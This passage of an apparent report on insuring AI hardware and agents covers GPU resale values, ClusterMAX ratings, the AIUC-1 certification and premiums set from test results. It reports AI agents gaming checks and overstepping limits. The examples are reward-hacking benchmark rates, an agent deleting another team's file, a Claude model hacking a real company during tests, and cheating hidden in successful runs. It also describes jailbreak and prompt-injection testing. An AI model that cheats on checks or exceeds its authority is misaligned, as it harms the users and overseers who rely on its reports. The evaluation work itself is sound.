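As at Hyperion, the payout depends on who sets the value. In September 2026 Nvidia showed investors a chart in which AI hardware kept much of its value beyond five years. The figures, from Silicon Data, came from a model that adds up the rent a chip might earn over an assumed eight-year life and discounts it to present value. Burry pointed out that they were not resale prices. The method is legitimate for an owner who plans to keep renting out the chip, but a lender that repossesses chips has to sell them, so it needs to know what buyers would pay.

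Suppose a policy guarantees that a batch of chips will be worth $30 million in four years. At that point, a pricing model values them at $35 million, but the best offer is $15 million. The lender collects nothing if the policy relies on the model and $15 million if it relies on an actual sale, in which case the insurer will want to be sure the sale was honest. An independent appraiser is a common compromise, but needs records of bulk sales that brokers keep private. A guarantee from Nvidia has a further complication, because Nvidia decides when the chip's replacement goes on sale, which affects the chip's resale value.

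### How ClusterMAX rates operators

Two operators with identical chips can earn different rents. SemiAnalysis found that Google's older H100 clusters trained some models 10% to 20% more slowly than average and argued that customers should pay correspondingly less. SemiAnalysis's ClusterMAX ratings, first published in March 2025, compare operators on ten criteria: security, ease of starting and expanding a cluster, job-scheduling software, storage, networking, reliability, monitoring, pricing, partnerships and availability of chips.

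SemiAnalysis rents or borrows a cluster and tests it for about five days. The quick tests measure how long it takes to install standard software and to load a model into a GPU's memory. In the second edition, a 22-gigabyte software download took under 10 seconds at CoreWeave and more than four minutes at many Bronze operators. Longer tests check whether chips exchange data at full speed and whether a training job across several servers runs as fast as it should. SemiAnalysis also interviews customers, more than 200 by the third edition.

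*ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) reports that SemiAnalysis sent operators its criteria in advance, and that some then rushed to install software they had never used before. SemiAnalysis penalised long delays and asked customers what they had actually received. It acknowledges that it cannot measure reliability at scale over time, which is what a lender to an operator with availability targets would most want to know.

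The latest edition, *ClusterMAX 3.0* by Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026), covers 77 operators:

| Tier | Operators named in the summary |
|---|---|
| Platinum | CoreWeave, Nebius |
| Gold | Google Cloud, Oracle |
| Silver | Azure, Lambda, Firmus, TensorWave, GMI |
| Bronze | Crusoe and others |

The ratings below Bronze are Participation Ribbon, for operators that do the bare minimum, and then Underperforming. SemiAnalysis lists services it couldn't test as Unavailable. Nebius moved up to Platinum after SemiAnalysis deliberately caused a fault in one of its Nvidia racks. *Reliability Tests Crown CoreWeave* (Scott, 2026) reports that the system detected the fault immediately and restored the server without human help in 8 hours and 40 minutes. Other racks of the same type needed someone to intervene.

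The tiers are relative, so an operator can drop without getting any worse. In September 2026, 19 operators earned a medal, down from 37 in November 2025, partly because SemiAnalysis raised its standards. Crusoe fell from Gold to Bronze in those ten months. If a loan agreement required an operator to stay at Silver, the operator could default because its rivals had improved. SemiAnalysis also forbids using the ratings to structure or value financial products without its written consent, according to its legal notice.

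SemiAnalysis sells subscriptions, research and consulting. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025), in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*, state that no client's payment depends on a rating. This policy rules out charging for a particular tier, but an operator could still be a valued client. Microsoft and Oracle, whose clouds ClusterMAX rates, contributed GPUs to another SemiAnalysis benchmark, according to TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel launches InferenceMax* (2025). Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis's founder, has disclosed that he personally invested in Fluidstack, which had a Gold rating in 2025 and moved to Unavailable in 2026. Microsoft's Azure fell from Gold to Silver. Neither change looks like favouritism, though outsiders can't rerun most of the tests. The criteria also give credit for investment from Nvidia or AMD, which is better evidence of an operator's access to chips than of how well it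 runs them.

A high ClusterMAX tier is also no substitute for a credit rating. CoreWeave has held Platinum throughout, yet in the third quarter of 2026 it earned $207 million from operations and paid $846 million in net interest. Weak operators can do well in a shortage. In an interview with Kantrowitz, *Can AI Keep Growing Exponentially?*, Jordan Nanos of SemiAnalysis described a market in which GPU providers build successful businesses without particularly good service. ClusterMAX may be more useful for predicting which operators will keep their customers once chips are plentiful.

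### MLPerf and data-centre tiers

MLPerf is a set of speed tests from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The training tests measure how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality, and the inference tests measure how quickly it handles requests to a trained model. Companies run the tests themselves and submit the results, which MLCommons and other participants review. A good result proves that one system reached a certain speed. The company chose that system and had time to tune it, so the result doesn't show how the rest of its fleet performs in an ordinary month.

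A test can also leave out some of the electricity an operator pays for. The operator Firmus measured electricity use at its servers for an MLPerf submission, and MLCommons reviewed that figure. The figure excluded the rest of the data centre, including much of the cooling.

Nvidia's Exemplar Cloud certificate requires an operator to reach 95% of Nvidia's reference speed. PaleBlueDot AI (2026) announced that one of its clusters had exceeded 98% of that speed in six training tests. The certificate shows customers that the operator set up the cluster properly, but Nvidia both issues it and sells the chips in the cluster.

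The Uptime Institute's tier certificates cover the data-centre building. In a Tier III data centre, staff can service any part of the power and cooling without shutting down the computers. A Tier IV centre can also keep running after a single unplanned failure. The Institute certifies designs and finished buildings separately, so a lender should check which certificate it has been shown.

Neither certificate covers the servers, where most of the downtime may occur. People often associate Tier III with 99.982% availability, or about 1.6 hours of downtime a year. Delta's A100 servers had 99.4% availability, equivalent to 53 hours of downtime a year.

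### What an inspection of used GPUs should record

A buyer, appraiser or residual value insurer would need much the same facts about each chip:

| Item | Evidence | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Operator's monitoring logs | Two chips bought on the same day may have worked very different amounts |
| Load | Utilisation and power draw over time | Heavy use may shorten the remaining life |
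| Temperature | Chip and memory readings, including swings | Repeated heating and cooling can loosen connections |
| Errors | Error codes, memory repairs, stress tests | Shows faults that a short demonstration would miss |
| Configuration | Serial numbers, memory size, server, firmware | Decides who can use the chip |
| Title | Invoices, leases, registers of lenders' claims | Shows whether the seller is free to sell it |

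A GPU's record of memory repairs is especially useful to an inspector. An H100 can replace a faulty row of memory with a spare, but it has only 512 spares. Eight of these replacements failed on Delta, and both of the H100s that its staff removed had this problem. An inspector should therefore record how many repairs a chip has made and whether any failed.

ClusterMAX's list of health checks would be a reasonable starting point for the stress test. The checks include running Nvidia's diagnostic software, measuring how fast data moves between chips, and running sustained heavy calculations. Cao and colleagues stress-tested their used V100s, rejected the unsuitable ones and still kept 10% more than they needed.

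Configuration can roughly triple a GPU's price. The same paper lists a 40-gigabyte A100 at $1,900 and, elsewhere, an A100 at $5,800, presumably the 80-gigabyte version. Many data-centre GPUs also fit only a particular type of server board, so a chip sold without its server has fewer buyers.

An inspector can test a chip for errors at any time, but nobody can reconstruct its past hours of use and temperatures if the operator has deleted the logs. A lender should ask for copies of the logs every month from the start of the loan, because an operator close to bankruptcy may stop keeping them. The lender should also match serial numbers against its own list of collateral, in case the operator has pledged the same chips to someone else.

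## Certifying AI agents for insurance: AIUC-1

An AI agent's behaviour depends on what people ask it and which tools it can use, so an insurer can't inspect it the way a lender inspects a used chip. AIUC-1 is a standard meant to make agents insurable by combining an audit with repeated tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic. According to *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic. His co-founder Rajiv Dattani was chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

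Companies that build agents pay AIUC for a certificate, and they can also buy insurance through AIUC. They mostly want the certificate to show to their own customers. For example, a bank considering a customer service agent can read the AIUC-1 report before deciding whether to trust the agent. An insurer reading the same report wants to know how often the agent will cause a claim.

### What a company has to show

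AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 filing with the FSB, includes the text of the standard as of 15 July. It has 51 requirements in six areas:

| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data away from another |
| Security | 10 | Detect attempts to manipulate the agent |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or off-topic answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent invented answers |
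| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs and plan for failures |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks or weapons |

Each requirement has controls, which are specific measures that a company supplies evidence for. Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* puts the number of controls at 130, half mandatory and half optional. Which controls apply depends on whether the agent writes text, speaks, produces code or takes actions.

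AIUC's filing illustrates this with an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The company being audited would show the auditor the settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, the limits on its transactions, and the records of what it did. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. Having an employee approve sensitive actions is optional.

Several whole requirements are optional too, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review and letting people stop or redirect the agent in real time. Yet in the same filing, AIUC recommends that staff at financial institutions be able to pause an agent and that someone test whether the pause works. An insurer that agrees would have to require both in its policy, because certification doesn't guarantee either.

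For the two requirements on harm to society, AIUC relies mainly on test results reported by the developer of the underlying model.

### The July revision for coding agents

AIUC may update the standard every quarter. It merged two requirements into others early in 2026 and seems to have added two in July, both aimed mainly at agents that write software. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (2026), published in March, lists one fewer requirement in each of the data and security areas.

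The new data requirement is to keep passwords and access keys from leaking through prompts, logs or generated code. The new security requirement is to steer the agent toward safe coding habits, such as using established login software. It also suggests checking that any software package the agent recommends exists, because coding agents sometimes make up package names, and an attacker can publish malicious software under a made-up name and wait for someone to install it.

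Neither addition requires its own outside test. An auditor could confirm that a company has safeguards against insecure code without anyone outside the company measuring how much insecure code the agent still writes. The company can close this gap by listing insecure code among its high-risk outputs, which outsiders must test.

The total stayed at 51 because the March count included the two retired requirements. An insurer that requires AIUC-1 certification for cover should specify the release, because the requirements can change while the total stays the same.

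### Quarterly tests without a published pass mark

AIUC-1 requires third-party testing of an agent at least every three months. The tests cover resistance to attack, use of tools, invented, harmful or off-topic answers, and any other serious risks the company has identified. AIUC runs the tests itself. Typical attacks include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's restrictions, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in text that the agent reads.

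The standard does not set a maximum failure rate. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview by an investor in AIUC, Kvist says much of the standard is about disclosure, because a hospital and a retailer can tolerate different risks. Customers see the test results in the report and decide for themselves.

That is reasonable for a bank with time to read the report. But the certificate is pass or fail, so AIUC must still decide how many failures are too many. Without a published limit, an agent that fails 0.5% of its tests and one that fails 5% could both hold the certificate. Insurers need the test results and a description of the tests, since a higher failure rate might only mean harder tests.

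A certificate lasts 12 months, during which AIUC-1 requires a company to assign someone to approve important changes, such as a new underlying model, and to test them internally. If the company changes models the day after a quarterly test, nearly three months could pass before anyone outside the company tests the new version. AIUC told the FSB that such a change should prompt a reassessment of whatever it affects.

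The standard also doesn't specify what happens to a certificate if an agent does badly in a quarterly test. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

### How ElevenLabs got its certificate and policy

ElevenLabs makes AI voices, and its customers use its platform to build agents that talk to callers. On 11 February 2026 ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it was the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. Limebear, who works there, describes four stages of certification, which together usually take four to eight weeks:

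1. AIUC and the company establish what the agents can do and which safeguards are missing.
2. The company fills the gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the live system and looks for failures such as data leaks and invented answers.
4. An auditor reviews the evidence.

Limebear says the auditor then decides whether to issue the certificate. But AIUC, the better authority on its own procedure, says in its filing that it issues the certificate itself after reviewing the auditor's material.

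The third stage for ElevenLabs consisted of 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. ElevenLabs says the tests confirmed that its agents were robust, but its announcement does not give the number of failures, which an insurer would need.

The announcement doesn't name an auditor either. AIUC had approved its first outside auditor, the compliance firm Schellman, only eight days earlier. Schellman may have worked on the certification while its approval was pending, or AIUC may have reviewed the controls itself.

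The certificate's scope is also unclear. Customers have built more than three million agents on the platform, each with its own instructions, data and tools. ElevenLabs says that these agents start up to 75% of the way to certification, which implies that each needs its own certificate. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, got one for its voice agent in four weeks.

AIUC told the FSB that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that a customer has configured a particular system properly. By that reasoning, a bank can't rely on ElevenLabs' certificate for an agent that quotes the bank's own loan rates. The agent might quote an old rate because the bank gave it an outdated document, and a test of the platform would not catch that.

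### What the policy covers

TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) summarises an interview in which Kvist said the cover includes financial loss from invented answers, data leaks and unauthorised advice. Companies pick the three to five risks that worry them most, and AIUC designs the policy with traditional insurers, which carry the losses.

Most of the other terms are undisclosed:

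| Term | Public information |
|---|---|
| Insurer | ElevenLabs mentions "leading insurers" but names none |
| Limit | Not published for ElevenLabs |
| Premium and deductible | Not published |
| Exclusions | Not published |
| Agents covered | Agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, with no list or stated conditions |

AIUC advertised cover of up to $50 million when it launched, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*, but ElevenLabs may have bought much less. *AIUC-1 explained*, on the careers website PowerToFly, says the insurance works through Lloyd's of London. This is plausible, but ElevenLabs' announcement doesn't mention Lloyd's.

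InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the policy covers the actions of agents that customers deploy. If so, customers need to know whether they share one coverage limit. Suppose they share a $50 million limit, and a faulty update costs 20,000 of them $5,000 each. Their losses would total $100 million, so they could recover only half on average.

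The exclusions could matter even more. For example, if the policy excluded faults in another company's foundation model, it might leave many invented answers uncovered.

### Four ways to deal with invented answers

AIUC-1 overlaps with three better-established frameworks. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). STAR for AI is a public register run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that also contributed to AIUC-1.

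Their differences are easiest to see in a single case. Air Canada's chatbot once invented a refund policy, and the airline had to compensate a passenger who relied on it. An airline that wanted to prevent a repeat would have to do quite different things under each framework:

| Framework | What the airline does about invented answers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Installs safeguards, writes a plan for costly errors and has outsiders test the chatbot every quarter | An auditor checks the safeguards and AIUC tests the chatbot |
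| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assesses its AI risks, chooses how to treat them and follows its own process | An accredited certifier audits the process |
| NIST's framework | Uses NIST's suggestions for managing and measuring the risk | Nobody, unless the airline arranges it |
| STAR for AI | Answers a questionnaire about its controls | Nobody at the first level; an outside certifier at the second |

AIUC-1 is the most specific. Its suggested safeguards include requiring citations for factual claims and flagging low-confidence answers. The plan for costly errors must cover how the airline will tell customers and what it will do immediately, such as freezing the chatbot. According to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, an unofficial copy of part of the standard, the quarterly test is mandatory for agents that produce text or speech.

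Under ISO 42001, the airline could get a certificate even if its chatbot invented one answer in 20, as long as it had identified the problem and followed its process for handling it. Sensiba, which audits companies against both standards, says that ISO 42001 does not measure whether an agent's safeguards work. But certification helps show whether the company would notice and respond to a rise in errors, which is useful to an insurer covering a whole year.

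NIST calls invented answers "confabulation" and lists it as one of 12 risks of generative AI. Its suggestions include checking the sources a system cites, before and after release. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, argues that most companies test for confabulation but fail to assign responsibility for it or manage it over time. An insurer could base a questionnaire on NIST's list, but NIST offers no certificate that the insurer could require.

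Of these certificates, AIUC-1 involves the most testing of the chatbot itself, but like the others, it does not require a low error rate. An insurer would learn more from the quarterly test report than from any of the certificates.

### How AIUC approves auditors

AIUC decides who may audit against its standard. Schellman (2026) announced on 3 February that it was the first authorised auditor. Sensiba names Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as other authorised auditors. Coalfire (2026) said in May that its approval was provisional, and some of the others may be too.

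Sensiba's approval is also provisional. Sensiba says this means it is undergoing a witness audit, in which the approving body normally watches the firm audit a real client. It will receive full approval if it completes that audit to AIUC's standards. Auditors review code, settings and logs from the live system, while AIUC does the testing.

Two large certification companies, BSI and LRQA, are also involved. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers to audit a company's AI governance, policies and operational controls for AIUC-1, but does not explain how AIUC approved BSI. LRQA described itself as a pilot partner and was looking for its first clients.

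Both companies are accredited for ISO 42001. BSI's accreditation comes from the national accreditation bodies of the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. AIUC-1 has no equivalent outside accreditor, so a BSI audit against AIUC-1 does not mean that any of those bodies has reviewed the work.

### The criticism of AIUC's combined roles

AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser calls this chain of incentives his most consequential concern, and cites Zack Korman's argument that it creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before 2008, when the companies being rated paid the agencies.

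Some of the conflicts are visible in how AIUC works. Certification costs five to six figures a year, and a company that fails is unlikely to renew. ElevenLabs was a customer and also contributed to the requirements for voice agents. Dattani also said in the interview that AIUC gave its smallest customer, then a company of two or three people, hands-on help putting the required safeguards in place. In that case AIUC was testing safeguards it had helped build.

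The outside auditors only partly solve this problem. The company seeking a certificate chooses its auditor, and Zeltser notes that firms selling other security audits have competed by promising a fast, easy process. An AIUC-1 auditor also depends on AIUC for accreditation, which could make it reluctant to question AIUC's tests.

Zeltser also objects that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so a company can choose which system to certify. It might submit a simple chatbot and leave out the agent that makes payments. In its FSB filing, AIUC proposed a definition and urged that every assessment identify the exact system and its permissions. An insurer should compare the system described in the assessment with the agents named in the policy.

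AIUC has acknowledged its commercial interest in certification. It also warned the FSB that relying on a few assurance providers could create "correlated false confidence". That warning applies to AIUC too, because a weakness in its tests would affect every agent it certifies.

### What AIUC loses when a certified agent fails

AIUC replies that selling insurance gives it a reason to be strict. Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that credit rating agencies had little at stake besides their reputation, whereas AIUC would have money at risk. Dattani said AIUC would become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers. The insurers would pay AIUC according to the profit on those policies, so large claims would reduce or eliminate its pay.

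This means AIUC can lose income, but the insurers pay the claims. Whether its incentive is strong enough depends on the amounts, which are not public. Suppose a policy leaves $160,000 after expenses to cover claims and profit, and AIUC receives 25% of whatever remains after claims. It also makes $50,000 from certifying the agent. In a year without claims, AIUC earns $90,000. After a $5 million claim, the insurer has lost $4.84 million, while AIUC loses its $40,000 commission and keeps the $50,000 from certification.

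AIUC would have more to lose, and so a real reason to turn away a dangerous agent, if the insurer calculated the commission on all its policies together. With 50 such policies and no claims, the commission would be $2 million. One $5 million claim would reduce it to $750,000, so AIUC would lose $1.25 million.

AIUC's and the insurer's incentives still differ for agents that are only somewhat too risky. In this example, the insurer loses money on average if an agent's chance of causing a $5 million claim is above 3.2% a year, but AIUC also earns money from the certificate, so it makes money on average until the chance reaches 7.2%. If claims have already wiped out the year's profit, AIUC loses no further commission by issuing another weak certificate.

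The argument fails entirely for a company that gets a certificate but buys no insurance, because AIUC then earns its fee with no commission at risk. Dattani doesn't expect every agent to need insurance.

Kvist also argued that insurers would stop working with AIUC after large losses, which would put it out of business. This threat is probably the stronger incentive, but it could take years to take effect because large claims are rare and lawsuits are slow. TBPN Digest reports that Kvist expects AIUC to lose money at first while it collects data. If the early policies make no profit, AIUC will have little commission to lose in the years when its tests are least proven.

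The insurers have the strongest reason to check AIUC's work, since they pay when it is wrong. They could commission their own tests of a sample of certified agents, or require AIUC to bear a fixed share of each claim.

### Evidence that certification reduces losses

There appears to be no public evidence that certified agents cause fewer or smaller losses than similar uncertified agents. The closest evidence is Kvist's account of AIUC's tests, in which agents sometimes fail up to 25% of certain attacks in the first round. After the companies add safeguards, those failure rates often drop by 90%, which would bring a 25% rate down to 2.5%.

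That is a large improvement, but AIUC selected the attacks and measured the results. After seeing the first round, a company can also fix those weaknesses but remain vulnerable to other attacks. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, raised this problem, citing *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper in which human attackers eventually got past every defence. Kvist agreed that no safeguard is a complete solution and said that deciding when to stop testing is a judgement call.

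Claims data would be more convincing, but an insurer would need a lot of it. Suppose agents without a certificate produce two claims a year per hundred policies, and certification cuts that to one. An insurer would need about 2,350 policies on certified agents and as many on uncertified ones, all running for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

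Even then, careful companies may be more likely to apply for a certificate, and they would probably have fewer claims even without one. An insurer could compare each company's claims before and after certification, though it would have to allow for any changes the company made to its agents in the meantime.

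## Setting an insurance price from tests of agents

Trout and colleagues propose setting premiums from test results because claims records would lag behind the agents that customers run. The insurer would use an agent's failure rate in simulated work where it would normally use past claims.

Four of the paper's 37 authors, Cristian Trout, Tom Fehring, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, work for AIUC, which would gain if insurers adopted the idea. The other authors include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in the paper.

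### The premium formula

The proposed formula is:

*Premium = severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor ÷ (1 − profit margin)*

The first three terms give the expected loss. Severity is the average cost of an incident, probability is the chance of one each time someone uses the agent, and exposure is the amount of use.

An insurer can start estimating severity from claims that had nothing to do with AI. A chatbot that gives bad financial advice creates much the same liability as an employee who does. Public databases of AI incidents rarely give costs in dollars, so the insurer's own files are more useful.

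Insurers usually estimate exposure from a company's revenue or size. That works badly for agents, because one company may use an agent to summarise a few internal documents while another of the same size has agents answering all its customers. Trout and colleagues would rather measure exposure by the number of requests to the model or the amount of text it processes.

The next three terms adjust the expected loss. The system factor is lower for agents with better safeguards. For example, a design called CaMeL rules out certain attacks by keeping an agent's instructions separate from the data it reads, whereas an inventive attacker can get past a filter that looks for suspicious text. Discounts in other kinds of insurance suggest how large this one could be. They reach about 40% for nuclear plants with good safety reports and 25% for companies with excellent cybersecurity. The sector factor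 reflects how much harm a mistake can do, which is usually more at a brokerage than in a shop's stockroom. The accumulation factor, which has the least evidence behind it, covers the chance that one cause hits many policyholders at once.

### What each kind of test supplies

| Test | What the tester does | Use in setting a price |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Gives many models the same standard tasks | Screening applicants and spotting trends |
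| Performance evaluation | Simulates the agent's own work, without attacks | Probability |
| Red teaming | Attacks the agent | Upper end of severity |
| Fault injection | Breaks one part of a system and watches the rest | Severity where several agents work together |

Suppose a retailer wants to insure an agent that handles refunds. A benchmark would show how the underlying model compares with others, but not how it behaves with the retailer's instructions and software. A performance evaluation would test the complete agent on thousands of typical customer requests and count the wrong refunds.

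Red teamers would look for the largest refund they could talk the agent into paying. Trout and colleagues recommend long conversations for this, because an agent that refuses a request at first often gives in by the tenth message.

In fault injection, which Trout and colleagues call chaos testing, a tester might corrupt the order records that the refund agent receives from another agent. Netflix, Amazon and Google developed the practice to make their computer systems more reliable. Trout and colleagues don't assign it to a term in the formula, but it seems most relevant to severity, because a fault that spreads can turn one wrong refund into hundreds.

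### A worked premium

In an invented example, the retailer's agent handles 1 million conversations a year and fails in 0.02% of them. One failure in 100 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $25,000. The insurer applies a factor of 0.9 for good safeguards, 1.2 for the sector and 1.3 for accumulation, and wants a 20% profit margin.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Failures a year | 1,000,000 × 0.02% | 200 |
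| Claims a year | 200 ÷ 100 | 2 |
| Expected loss | 2 × $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Adjusted loss | $50,000 × 0.9 × 1.2 × 1.3 | $70,200 |
| Premium | $70,200 ÷ 0.8 | $87,750 |

A performance evaluation can provide only the 0.02% failure rate. How many failures lead to claims depends on whether customers notice, complain and sue, and an insurer can learn that only from real incidents.

The adjustments can also count the same thing twice. If the tester ran the agent with its safeguards switched on, the 0.02% already reflects them, and the insurer should not take off another 10%. A discount makes sense only for safeguards that the test left out, such as an employee who reviews large refunds the next day. If the $25,000 came from claims against retailers, it already includes much of what the sector factor is meant to add.

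The formula leaves out the insurer's expenses. If commissions and administration took 25% of the premium, the insurer would have to charge about $127,600 to keep its 20% margin.

Rare large claims also make pricing difficult. If one claim in 1,000 costs $5 million instead of $25,000, the average claim rises to almost $30,000 and the expected loss rises by a fifth. At two claims a year, this policy would produce such a claim once every 500 years on average. Red teaming can show that a $5 million loss is possible, but not how often it would happen.

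### How many test runs an insurer needs

Suppose a tester runs the agent 1,000 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is:

*(1 − p)^n*

Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, or 0.3% for 1,000 runs. That is 15 times the 0.02% in the example, so the expected loss could be as high as $750,000 and the premium $1.3 million.

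The tester needs about 15,000 conversations without a failure to rule out failure rates above 0.02%. An agent that fails in exactly 0.02% of conversations would average three failures in that many, and would have only a 5% chance of passing. An agent would need a true failure rate of about 0.0015% to have an 80% chance of passing, so one with a rate well below 0.02% could still easily fail the test.

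An insurer could base its price on the average of the possible failure rates rather than the worst rate that fits the result, because expected loss depends on the average. If it started by treating every rate as equally likely, 1,000 runs without a failure would lower its estimate to about 0.1% and the expected loss to $250,000, which is still five times too high.

Results from similar agents would help more. Suppose an insurer treats its knowledge of other refund agents as equivalent to seeing one failure in 5,000 runs. Adding 1,000 runs of the new agent without a failure gives an estimated failure rate of one in 6,000, or 0.017%, and an expected loss of about $42,000. But most of the evidence for that estimate comes from other companies' agents. Trout and colleagues value tests because they measure the particular system, but a small test adds little information about that system's rarest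 failures.

A tester can also concentrate on risky conversations. If refund disputes make up 2% of conversations and cause all the costly failures, the tester needs to show only that the agent fails in less than 1% of disputes, which would take about 300 runs without a failure. This works only if the other 98% are harmless, which the insurer would have to check separately.

A tester can miss a serious problem even after 15,000 runs. thezvi's blog post *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs that accidentally had open internet access. In three of them, a Claude model hacked into a real company. At that rate, a tester doing 15,000 runs would have a 73% chance of seeing no such incident.

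Testers also have to decide which runs failed. Nobody will read 15,000 transcripts closely, so they tend to use another AI model as the judge. If the judge wrongly flags one good conversation in 1,000, it will raise about 15 false alarms in 15,000 runs, while a real failure rate of 0.02% would produce only three failures. The judge may also miss real failures. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its tests and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

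An insurer facing this much uncertainty might limit what it pays instead of charging more. An annual limit of $250,000 would cover ten average claims, so the retailer would almost certainly be fully covered if claims averaged the expected two a year. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, there would be about 30 claims, and the insurer would pay $250,000 rather than $750,000. The retailer would bear the remaining $500,000, even though it bought insurance to protect itself in such a year.

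### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

An insurer that can't afford its own tests might use public results instead. Gray Swan (2026), a company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December. This public tracker of AI safety tests has results from 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

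*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark for reward hacking, which means satisfying the check on a task without doing the task properly. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. Gray Swan runs each version of a scenario five times, and the score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models.

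| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These differences are large enough to matter to an underwriter, and so is the drop from 14.1% to 4.1% between two versions of Claude Opus. But the figures are imprecise, with a margin of error for Opus 5.5 that runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Repeating a scenario shows how consistently the agent behaves in it, but not how the agent would behave in situations outside the 25 scenarios.

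Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and has a policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, as well as security products that look more necessary when models do badly. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks and makes some of the models that Gray Swan ranks. An Nvidia model did worst on resistance to prompt injection, though Nvidia does not appear to have helped develop that test.

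According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, the 12 benchmarks support Nvidia's Model Risk Bench, a public set of tools that finds weaknesses in models and helps developers train the models to correct them. This training should make the models safer, but if the training material is close to the tests, the scores could improve more than the behaviour.

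### What the tracker's scores mean for one deployment

An underwriter can't put a cheating rate into the premium formula as the probability of failure. Gray Swan gives agents an opportunity to cheat in every scenario, while most ordinary tasks may offer none. For a particular deployment, the number of incidents is:

*Cheating incidents = tasks × share that offer a chance to cheat × cheating rate*

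If an agent does 1 million tasks a year and 1% of them offer such a chance, a rate of 4.1% means 410 incidents and a rate of 62.8% means 6,280. If only 0.1% do, the figures fall to 41 and 628. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan believes agents meet such chances many times a day in ordinary work, but the frequency will surely differ between a refund agent and a coding agent.

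Scores also vary with the test. CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, put Opus 5.5's chance of cheating at 11%, Gemini's at 75% and Grok's at 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Like Gray Swan, it found Opus 5.5 much more honest than Grok. But its rate for Opus 5.5 is nearly three times Gray Swan's, so a premium based directly on CheatBench's rate would be nearly three times as high.

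The ranking changes with the hazard. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted prompt injection best, with 2.3% of attackers succeeding within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If each attempt is equally likely to succeed, the chance of success per attempt is about one in 650 for Argon and one in six for Nemotron. An insurer would still have to estimate how often anyone will attack the agent.

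An underwriter can use the tracker to decide which applicants need closer examination. A retailer whose refund agent runs on Grok 4.7 should expect to be asked who checks the agent's work. If the agent runs on Nemotron and reads emails from strangers, the insurer might refuse cover until the retailer limits what the agent can do without approval. The scores could also help set the system factor, but nobody has published data showing how large the adjustment should be.

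### Whether test results predict failures in use

No insurer appears to have published a comparison of agents' test scores with later insurance claims involving those agents. Related research gives reasons to expect a mismatch between scores and claims.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found that agents did worse on real work than their benchmark scores implied. It also found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that take eight hours or more. A tester who checked only whether runs passed would have counted the runs with cheating as successes.

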